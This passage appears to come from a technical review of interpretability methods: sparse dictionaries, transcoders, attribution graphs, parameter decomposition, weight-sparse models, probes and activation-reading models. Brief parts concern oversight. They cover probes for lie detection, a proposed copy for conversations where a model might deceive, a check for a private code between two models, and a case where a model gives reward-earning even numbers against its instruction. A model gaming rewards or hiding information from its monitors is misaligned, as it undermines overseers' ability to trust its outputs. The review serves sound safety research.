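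The test may be harder than the real problem. To recover k active features out of n, sparse optimisation needs a width on the order of k ln(n/k). For the test's 20 active features out of 3,200, that is about 101, so its 100 dimensions were very crowded. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, with 160 active in one of the main settings. If the layer had that many features, the required width would be about 980, well below its actual width of 2,304. However, the test may be easier in another respect, because its artificial features were independent, and correlations bring problems such as absorption. The researchers also tried a public benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again came closest to the true directions.

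### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody has a list of Gemma's true features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues used controls. They trained dictionaries while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. If a common test measures whether a dictionary has learned the network's features, these dictionaries should score much worse on it than fully trained ones.

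The first of the three controls had a fixed random decoder, so the latents' directions were random, but training could still determine when each latent was active. The second had a fixed random encoder, so each latent responded to a random direction, and training could adjust only its threshold and output direction. In the third, training could move the decoder directions, but their overlap with their starting points had to stay at 0.8 or above.

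The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

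The accuracy test trains a classifier on the single latent that best indicates a property, such as a profession or the sentiment of a review. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test transfers latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

Automatic descriptions predicted the latents' activity almost as accurately when the decoder was close to random (0.88) as after full training (0.90). With a fixed random encoder, about 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7. The accuracy of the best single latent depends partly on the number of candidates, because among 73,728 latents, some will match a given property by chance.

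These results show that passing the common tests isn't enough to establish that a dictionary contains the network's features. Still, across two models and several layers and settings, fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than random ones in all 30 comparisons, had a more accurate best latent in 21 and had a better editing score in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe the study as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, rather than an argument against using them.

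The controls are also only partly random, because an encoder trained with a fixed random decoder can still learn to detect meaningful properties. Tests that use descriptions or classifiers depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the controls can score well even though their output directions are random.

The decoder that had to stay close to its starting point also had considerable freedom. The researchers calculate that in 2,304 dimensions there is essentially no chance that any latent could reach a given feature. But a direction made of 0.8 times the random starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction satisfies the constraint. It overlaps with the feature by 0.6, whereas two random directions would typically overlap by about 0.02. Such a latent is a poor estimate of the feature's direction but still contains a lot of information about it.

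Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the latents of ordinary autoencoders also stay close to their random starting directions, because they saw little movement early in training, when reconstruction was already close to its best. If this were true of all latents, dictionaries with different starting points would share almost no directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half of their latents reappeared in nearly every run, which random starting directions can't explain. Their dictionaries were smaller and trained on a different model, so many of the latents in the Gemma dictionaries might still be close to their starting directions.

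Board games are an intermediate test case between artificial data and language. A program can list every true property of a chess position, such as a knight on f3, without looking at the model's activations. According to Chanin and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues used chess and Othello positions to develop objective measures of dictionary quality, though not for language models. Such a list is more reliable than a description of a latent, but it may still divide the board differently from the model, as the labels for black and white pieces did in the earlier Othello experiment.

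### Circles and unexplained variance

A dictionary gives each latent one direction, but some features may need several dimensions. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. Twelve evenly spaced latents, with only the closest one active, would leave an average of 2.3% of the squared length unexplained. Twenty-four would leave 0.6%. Adding latents improves the reconstruction, and each one has a sensible label, such as "about three o'clock". But the labels don't show that the latents are all parts of one circle.

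If all times were equally common, rotating all twelve directions by ten degrees would not change the average error, so the loss does not favor either the original set or the rotated one. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect different training runs to give different results for such multidimensional concepts.

The circle can reappear when researchers look at several latents together. Leask and colleagues describe a finding by Engels and colleagues that a cluster of GPT-2 latents traces a cycle when it reconstructs the names of the days of the week. The dictionary had preserved the shape, but someone examining its latents one at a time would probably have missed it.

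Other parts of the activations may not appear in the dictionary. Larger dictionaries explain more of the variance, but with diminishing returns. In Leask and colleagues' series for GPT-2, doubling the smallest dictionary reduced the squared error by 18%, while the last doubling, to 98,304 latents, reduced it by only 6%. The largest dictionary had 128 times as many latents as the smallest and 58% less error. All the dictionaries had the same amount of training data, so the largest might have improved further with more.

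Some of the remaining error probably comes from rare features that have no latent, and some from values that the encoder estimates badly. A larger dictionary or a better encoder could reduce these errors. But some error may come from structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions. Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that not all of the error breaks down into linear parts. This suggests that adding more latents of the same kind will not remove it completely.

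### Faulty dictionaries and superposition

A dictionary's failure to find features is weak evidence against superposition, because a language model may have features that the dictionary missed. In Korznikov and colleagues' first test, three of the four autoencoders missed features that TopK found.

Absorption is not evidence for superposition either, since it occurred with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Even if every feature had its own neuron, a sparse autoencoder trained on those neurons could still learn a latent for words starting with S that was inactive on "short". Splitting and merging can also occur without a shortage of dimensions. To avoid these faults, researchers need a loss that favours the network's own way of dividing up its input. Finding one is a different problem from separating overlapping directions.

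Curved features contradict the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but they are compatible with superposition. A hundred circles need 200 dimensions if all their planes are perpendicular to one another. In a layer with only 150 dimensions, some of the planes would have to overlap, but the network could still tell the circles apart if few of them were active at once. Recovering them would require a dictionary of planes as well as lines.

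## Recovering the computation as well as the features

Even a dictionary with none of these faults would list only the neurons of the simulated network. It would give each feature's direction and its value on any input, but it wouldn't show which features produce which others. If "French" and "recipe" are active in one layer and "French recipe" in the next, the network may have computed the third feature from the first two, or an attention module may have copied it from earlier in the text. To tell which happened, an interpreter needs the weights that connect the features.

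### Weights between overlapping features

The effective weight between two features, which researchers also call a virtual weight, follows from the feature directions and the network's matrices. But when directions overlap, some virtual weights have no counterpart in the larger network. Take the earlier directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.707, 0.707). In the larger network, let neuron P receive A with a weight of 1, let neuron Q receive B with a weight of 0.5, and let C connect to neither. The physical network can implement P with weights (1, 0) and Q with weights (0, 0.5), which gives these virtual weights:

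| From | To P | To Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The two weights from C are interference weights, which exist only because C overlaps with A and B. The weight from C to P is larger than the real weight from B to Q, so no size threshold keeps both real weights and removes both interference weights.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found the same problem in a trained network. They trained it to represent 128 features in 16 dimensions and compute ReLU(A**x** + **v**), where A was a sparse matrix they had chosen, so they could compare the virtual weights with the intended ones. The sizes of the real and interference weights overlapped strongly. They designed the task to reproduce a pattern in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model, where the apparent real and false weights of one latent also overlapped.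 They ask readers to place low confidence in all of this, as with preliminary results shown at a lab meeting.

A simpler version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, suggests a possible way to tell real weights from interference weights. When Olah and colleagues trained it twice from different starting points, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. They also propose testing a weight more directly, by removing it and seeing whether the loss rises. This test is impractical for a large model, because 10 million features have up to 100 trillion weights between them.

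The test is feasible in a very small model. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and writes out the roughly 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, latents and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN", which appears in "ACETYLCHOLINE", promotes "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The weight connects an input token to an output token without passing through a learned dictionary, so a faulty dictionary can't be the cause.

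Large weights weren't always misleading. For example, the largest weights from a latent for Chinese text favoured the bytes that begin Chinese characters, as they should. But helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so the researchers also ranked weights by how much each changed the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a total loss of about 3.3.

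That still leaves roughly 100 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. When the researchers kept only about as many virtual weights as the model has parameters, the model performed much worse. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit, though this estimate ignores how the weights interact. The Transformer Circuits Thread researchers suspect that tokens and latents are the wrong units. For example, if the model treats every token that ends a word the same way, one weight from "end of word" could replace thousands of weights from individual tokens.

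### Replacing the MLP

An MLP makes it even harder to connect one layer's features to the next layer's, because its neurons apply a nonlinearity between them. For example, a neuron that computes the AND of two features responds to one only if the other is also present, so no single weight describes either feature's influence. A latent from a sparse autoencoder may act through thousands of these nonlinear neurons.

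Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed in 2024 to replace the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Each latent i has a vector of input weights **u**ᵢ and an output direction **d**ᵢ. Because the residual stream simply adds up what the layers write to it, the direct influence of latent i on the input to a later latent j is

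zᵢ × (**d**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ)

where zᵢ is the value of latent i. Only zᵢ depends on the text. If **d**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ is 0.5, latent i contributes 1.5 to latent j when its value is 3, and 0.5 when its value is 1.

The fixed part of this formula is a virtual weight, so it can still include interference. Tracing one input at a time reduces the problem, because a latent with a value of zero contributes nothing, however large its weights are. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying single prompts.

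Shi and colleagues also point out that the formula gives one contribution to latent j's input, but does not show that this contribution makes latent j active. They add that the formula describes the transcoder, so it applies to the original model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP. Published results conflict on how well transcoders do this. Dunefsky and colleagues found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, whereas the first Gemma Scope release found them worse on all six layers it tested in Gemma 2 2B. Differences in how carefully each group tuned its training may explain the conflict.

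### Latents that span layers

Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so dictionaries for separate layers often learn the same feature. A crosscoder avoids this duplication by giving each latent directions in several layers. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. At large scale, however, it needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss.

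A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to the MLPs' outputs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million latents respectively. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

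**ŷ**ₗ = D₁→ₗ **z**₁ + D₂→ₗ **z**₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ **z**ₗ

where **ŷ**ₗ is the prediction for layer l, **z**₁ to **z**ₗ are the latent values up to that layer, and each matrix D holds the output directions from one layer's latents to another layer.

When the largest of these transcoders replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the model was wrong or more than 80% confident, which removed many easy tokens. Even so, a substitute that changes half of the remaining predictions isn't an accurate copy, and errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

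### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

To explain what the model does on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of tokens, and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream. They hold these fixed in the substitute. At every layer and token, they also add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, called an error node. The corrected substitute reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

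This match isn't evidence that the transcoder is right, because a transcoder that always predicted zero would match too. The error nodes would then contain the MLPs' entire output. Like the error terms in Marks and colleagues' circuits, the error nodes have no known meaning, and the method does not trace what causes them.

With everything else fixed, the only nonlinearities left are the latents' own thresholds. Each latent's input is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and error nodes, plus a constant. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the output. This pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

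In one example, the prompt contains the name of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" followed by an open bracket and the letter N, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote the first letter of each word, and from there to latents that promote "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the model's attention patterns, and the graph cannot show this effect because it holds those patterns fixed.

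The replacement score is the fraction of paths from the prompt to the output, weighted by strength, that pass only through latents and so avoid error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for per-layer ones. Cross-layer transcoders are clearly better by this measure, but about 39% of the influence still passes through error nodes, which have no interpretation.

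The paths are also shorter, with 2.3 steps on average instead of 3.7. This makes the graphs easier to read, but a shorter path may leave out steps that the model takes. For example, a model's first layer might compute "Texas" from "Dallas", and its second layer might compute "Austin" from "Texas". A cross-layer transcoder could represent this with one latent for each step, or with a single latent for "Dallas" that writes "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's.

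The sparsity penalty favours the single latent because it depends on the combined length of each latent's output directions. One latent with two perpendicular directions of length 1 has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two latents with one such direction each have a total length of 2. Both versions reproduce the model's output, but only the version with two latents has an arrow from "Texas" to "Austin". If a researcher replaced "Texas" with "California" between the layers, the model would answer "Sacramento", but the single latent would still write "Austin".

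Experiments of this kind are the main check on an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues changed latents in the original model and compared the effects with those the graph predicted. The effects were generally in the predicted direction, with some deviations. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same group wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples therefore show the method when it works, not its typical results.

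### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights instead of its activations. If θ is the list of all the weights, the aim is to write

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

so that the network needs only a few of the C components on any one input. Each component would then be something the network does, such as turning one pattern in the residual stream into another. Because the components are parts of the original weights, running them requires no separate network with its own architecture.

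*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It requires the components to add up to the original weights, to be needed as rarely as possible, and to be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network would qualify as a single component. To decide which components an input needs, the method estimates each one's influence on the output, called its attribution. In the paper's experiments, it recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some with features in superposition or spread over several layers. But each component took up as much memory as the entire network, so the method needed too much memory for large models.

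Later in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition reduced the computing resources needed by splitting each weight matrix into simpler pieces. Each piece reads the activation vector along one direction and writes the result along another. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can handle features in superposition.

The method also replaced attributions with a more direct test. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with g = 1 therefore always stays at full strength, while it should be possible to weaken or remove a piece with g = 0 without changing the output.

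Random numbers rarely produce the most harmful combination, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that searches for the numbers that change the output most. They used this method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to split all the matrices except the embeddings in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. On average, the model needed 205 of these pieces at each position in a text.

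The number of pieces in use barely depended on the number available. Goodfire tried half, one, two and four times the baseline number, and each time counted roughly 6,500 to 7,000 pieces that were active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders for the same model, by contrast, the number of active latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference to the requirement that unimportant pieces be harmless in any combination. Suppose the method tries to split a piece that handles French text into one copy for French recipes and another for all other French text. On a recipe, the first copy alone gives the right result. But the second copy counts as unimportant there, so the adversary may leave it on, which doubles the output. A stable count is therefore good evidence against splitting, though it doesn't show that each piece corresponds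 to one mechanism.

The pieces also cover attention, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. An attention module has several heads, each with its own attention pattern, and researchers have usually studied the heads one by one. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pieces that together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to those tokens, while removing most other pieces had little effect.

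### Removing pieces that should not matter

The decomposition only partly meets its own requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversary more and more steps to improve its choice, and used the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions, to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones.

| Steps of the adversary | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
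| 160 | 25 |
| 320 | 40 |

For comparison, Goodfire reports a divergence of about 67 when all of the model's weight matrices are set to zero. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore destroy most of what the model does.

Superposition itself may explain part of this. False signals with random signs mostly cancel, but an adversary can keep the positive ones and remove the negative ones. If 100 unneeded pieces each add or subtract 0.01, this raises the sum from about 0.1 to about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, but they say they don't know how much is enough. They also expect that better methods could achieve much more than they did.

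The model also does worse on ordinary tests with only the pieces that count as important. Its loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model reached that level after about a tenth of its training.

A case study shows why the harsher test is useful. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Searching without an adversary, the researchers found that the smallest set of pieces that predicts "her" has six members. Four carry the information that the princess is female to the next position, and two respond to "lost" by promoting pronouns. With these six alone, the probability rises to 0.895, but it falls below 0.0005 when an adversary chooses how much of the other pieces to keep.

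Repeating the search with an adversary gave a set of 150 pieces, which kept the probability at 0.443 in the worst case found. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they leave out much of the computation, including whatever suppresses competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues expect many published circuits to have the same fault, because most methods test a circuit with everything else switched off together. A small circuit of neurons could also have this fault.

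### One weight with two jobs

The equation for θ assumes that the weights are the sum of the mechanisms, and Olah and colleagues doubt that this is always so. For example, the layer h = x₁ − x₂ stores two features in one number, and the next step might need to double both. In the larger network, each feature has its own weight of 2. The physical network needs only one weight of 2, because 2h doubles whichever feature is present. The larger network's two weights add up to 4, so the physical weight equals their maximum rather than their sum.

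A parameter decomposition would treat this as one component that doubles h. That describes the physical network correctly but merges two connections of the simulated one. Olah and colleagues say that treating the shared weight as the more natural unit becomes less convincing when features share weights only partly. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet checked whether parameter decomposition separates real connections from interference in a network where both are known.

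The compute these methods need is a more immediate obstacle, since the largest model that Shi and colleagues list for them has about 100 million parameters. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), reduce the compute by decomposing only what the network does on chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large component. They used this method to extract, from a small transformer, a part that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The approach suits studying a known behaviour, but it leaves the contents of the large component unknown.

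### What would count as success

To recover the simulated network, a method would have to produce something that runs on its own and goes through the same intermediate steps as the original. Each approach falls short of this in a different way.

| Approach | What it provides | What it would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with virtual weights | Features and all the weights between them | That real weights can be separated from interference, and that few enough remain to understand |
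| Cross-layer transcoder | A substitute for the MLPs and a graph for each prompt | That the substitute works without error nodes, keeps the model's intermediate steps and explains its attention |
| Parameter decomposition | Pieces of the original weights | That unneeded pieces are harmless in realistic combinations, and how the needed ones interact |

Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same standard to their own attribution graphs. Such a graph shows how strongly one piece influenced another on one prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. To do that, researchers would also have to describe how the pieces combine at each nonlinearity, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

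Researchers could compare all three approaches directly on toy networks. Olah and colleagues knew the matrix A that their network had to imitate, so applying each approach to such a network would show which of them recover A. A method that recovered A might still fail on a language model, but one that failed on 128 known features would be hard to trust on a model with millions of unknown ones.

The true wiring of a language model is unknown, so the best available test is to predict the effect of a change before making it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon. They changed only the direction it writes to, aiming to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text, but the researchers say they picked a favourable case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same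 change with fewer side effects.

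## Methods that avoid a feature dictionary

Dictionaries and parameter decomposition are both meant to give a complete account of a model trained without regard for interpretability, but neither has achieved this. Researchers can avoid that task by training a network whose own neurons and weights are readable, or by reading only the information they need from an ordinary network.

### What readable neurons cost

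Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons holds 10,000 features in superposition. Giving each feature its own neuron would make the layer ten times as wide, and a weight matrix between two such layers would grow from 1 million entries to 100 million. If the layer kept its original width and each neuron held only one feature, the network would have to drop 9,000 features.

An early attempt to get readable neurons left the width alone and changed the nonlinearity. In *Softmax Linear Units*, which Anthropic published in June 2022, a neuron with the input zᵢ has the activation

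zᵢ × e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₘ)).

The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron whose input is far above all the others, and close to 0 for the rest. Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature is concentrated on one of them, with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the outputs are about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and the feature keeps nearly all its strength. If it is spread evenly over all four, with inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), the outputs are (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and it loses three quarters of its strength.

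In blinded tests, the share of neurons that people could quickly make sense of rose from about 35% to about 60%. The new function alone made the models perform worse, so the researchers added a normalisation step after it, which restored performance. But that step rescales the layer's output to a standard size, so it can amplify a pattern of small activations spread over many neurons. The researchers found evidence that some features had moved into such patterns. These features were harder to find than before, because people looking for large activations will miss them.

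Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small mixture-of-experts models on artificial features and found less superposition when a smaller fraction of a model's blocks of neurons was active at a time. They suggest that such models could be easier to interpret without performing worse, though experiments on toy models can't show whether this holds for language models.

Some evidence comes from larger models too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. A researcher who could ignore those activations would have far less to explain. However, the loss is an average over all text, so damage to a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would barely change it.

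In the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata goes further and blames the polysemantic neurons of early models on several ordinary, mostly fixable problems rather than on superposition. He says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, designers may not have to give up much performance to get readable neurons. But he acknowledges that networks also make some use of low activations, where features ended up in the models with softmax linear units.

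### Networks with few weights

A different design limits the number of weights connecting neurons. Reading a feature spread over 100 neurons takes 100 weights, while reading a feature with its own neuron takes only one. The limit therefore discourages superposition.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models under this constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With 2,000 entries in the residual stream, a neuron in such a model could read from about two. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero.

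Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. To measure how readable the models were, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held everything outside it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

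The circuit for closing a string has only nine weights, so it can be described in full. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, most of which play no part in this task. Some of these components also respond to other things in the training data.

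Another circuit was described in enough detail to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, causing the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

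Training and running these models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. One reason is that chips multiply full matrices far more efficiently than matrices with scattered zeros. Making the models wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved their performance and made their circuits easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also served other functions. The researchers suspect that either a little superposition is always useful or their models were still too narrow.

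*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, far more than in the dense model Pythia-70M. In a dense network, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, so a high interpretable fraction across all weights partly reflects how sparse the model is.

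Nobody is likely to run a leading commercial model this inefficiently, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the efficiency gap to close. They therefore also trained sparse models to imitate an existing dense one. Small networks called bridges convert one model's activations into the other's before every attention module and MLP. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

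They call these results preliminary. To save compute, they propose building such a copy only for a narrow and important kind of text, such as conversations in which a model might deceive someone. The copy would not explain the model's behaviour on other text.

### Reading one named property

When researchers know which property they are looking for, they can train a probe on labelled examples. The simplest kind takes the average activation vector of examples with the property and subtracts the average of examples without it. The result is a direction, and researchers can project new activations onto it to estimate whether the property is present.

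Suppose the features are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.707, 0.707), and we want a probe that detects C without our knowing that A and B exist. Our examples without C contain either A alone or B alone, equally often and at a strength of 1, so their average is (0.5, 0.5). If the examples with C contain nothing else, their average is (0.707, 0.707), and the difference between the averages points along (1, 1). The probe can therefore add the two activations, which gives 1.41 for C and 1 for A or B, and a threshold of 1.2 separates them. But if A and B occur together, the sum is 2 and the probe wrongly detects C.

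Badly chosen examples cause another error. "French" added (2, 1) to the activation vector and "recipe" added (1, 1). If every French text in our collection happens to be a recipe, and the other texts are neither French nor recipes, the difference between the two groups' average activations is (3, 2). The dot product with this difference is 13 for a French recipe and 0 for the other texts, so we might set the threshold halfway, at 6.5. An English recipe with a recipe value of 2 then gives 10, and the probe labels it French.

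Despite these risks, probes did better than dictionaries at finding named concepts in three comparisons from 2025. One of these, AxBench by Wu and colleagues, tested how well methods detect concepts in Gemma 2 models and steer the models towards them. Simple supervised directions were among the best detectors, and prompting was the best way to steer. Sparse autoencoder latents were not competitive at either task.

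Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on latents with probes trained on raw activations across 113 classification datasets. Some tests used conditions where latents might be expected to help, such as few examples, many wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. Probes trained on latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, its ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on kinds of text they had not been trained on. Probes limited to a few latents did clearly worse on that text.

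Some faults of dictionaries help explain these results. A dictionary's reconstruction omits part of the activation vector, which a probe on the raw activations can still use. A latent for words starting with S may be inactive on "short", but a probe trained with "short" among its labeled examples learns to detect it. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls linear probes the "dumbest possible technique" but reports that dictionaries have generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

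Defenders of dictionaries reply that these tests gave the probes their biggest advantage by supplying the concept and the labels. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has neither, but can look for a candidate concept among a dictionary's latents, then collect examples and train a probe for it. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue for this division of labour in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

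The result on steering also depends on how researchers choose the latent. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model write about it, and found that few latents do both well. A latent chosen by the text that activates it therefore often has little effect on the output. When they filtered out latents with little effect, steering worked two to three times better and became competitive with supervised methods. This weakens AxBench's case against steering with latents, but not its finding about detection.

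### Asking questions about an activation

A probe tests for one property, and testing for another requires new labels. An activation oracle is a language model that generates written answers to questions about an activation vector. Researchers insert the vector into the oracle's prompt in place of a word's embedding and add a question such as "What language is this text in?"

Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in December 2025, building on earlier work that trained models to answer questions about activations. Training an oracle requires activations for which researchers know the answer. For example, they can instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations as it does so, and train the oracle to name the topic without seeing the instruction. Another exercise requires no labelling, because the oracle only has to reproduce the words that came just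 before the recorded activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that, on four tasks, their best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals. The oracles could also recover information that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that did not appear in the text it was reading.

An oracle can also make things up, because it is trained to give fluent answers and the question suggests what kind of answer to give. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in oracles that Anthropic's researchers trained for Claude Opus 4.6. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently attributed the model's reply to how memorable a brand name was, which was irrelevant. Rewording a question could also change the scores by about ten percentage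 points. The researchers trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, so a better training method might reduce both problems.

### Describing an activation in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose a method that needs no questions or labels, the natural language autoencoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation vector and rebuilds it, but a short text takes the place of the list of latents. One language model, the verbaliser, receives the vector and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to produce the original vector. The loss is

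L = |**a** − R(V(**a**))|²

where V(**a**) is the verbaliser's text and R turns the text back into a vector.

The reconstructor can be trained by ordinary regression. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning because its output consists of separate words, which can't be adjusted smoothly. It writes several descriptions of each vector, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a smaller error. Both models start as copies of the model under study. Before the main training, they are trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to the recorded token. This initial training brings the explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

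The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so training could produce a private code between the two models. In early experiments without the practice stage, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. To test for a code in the finished autoencoders, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes barely affected the reconstruction, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

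Editing a description can test whether the model uses what it describes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit and its rhymes with a mouse and suitable rhymes, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. When the addition was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

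That edit could simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit contained no instruction to choose one. An edit of the same size in a random direction had less effect.

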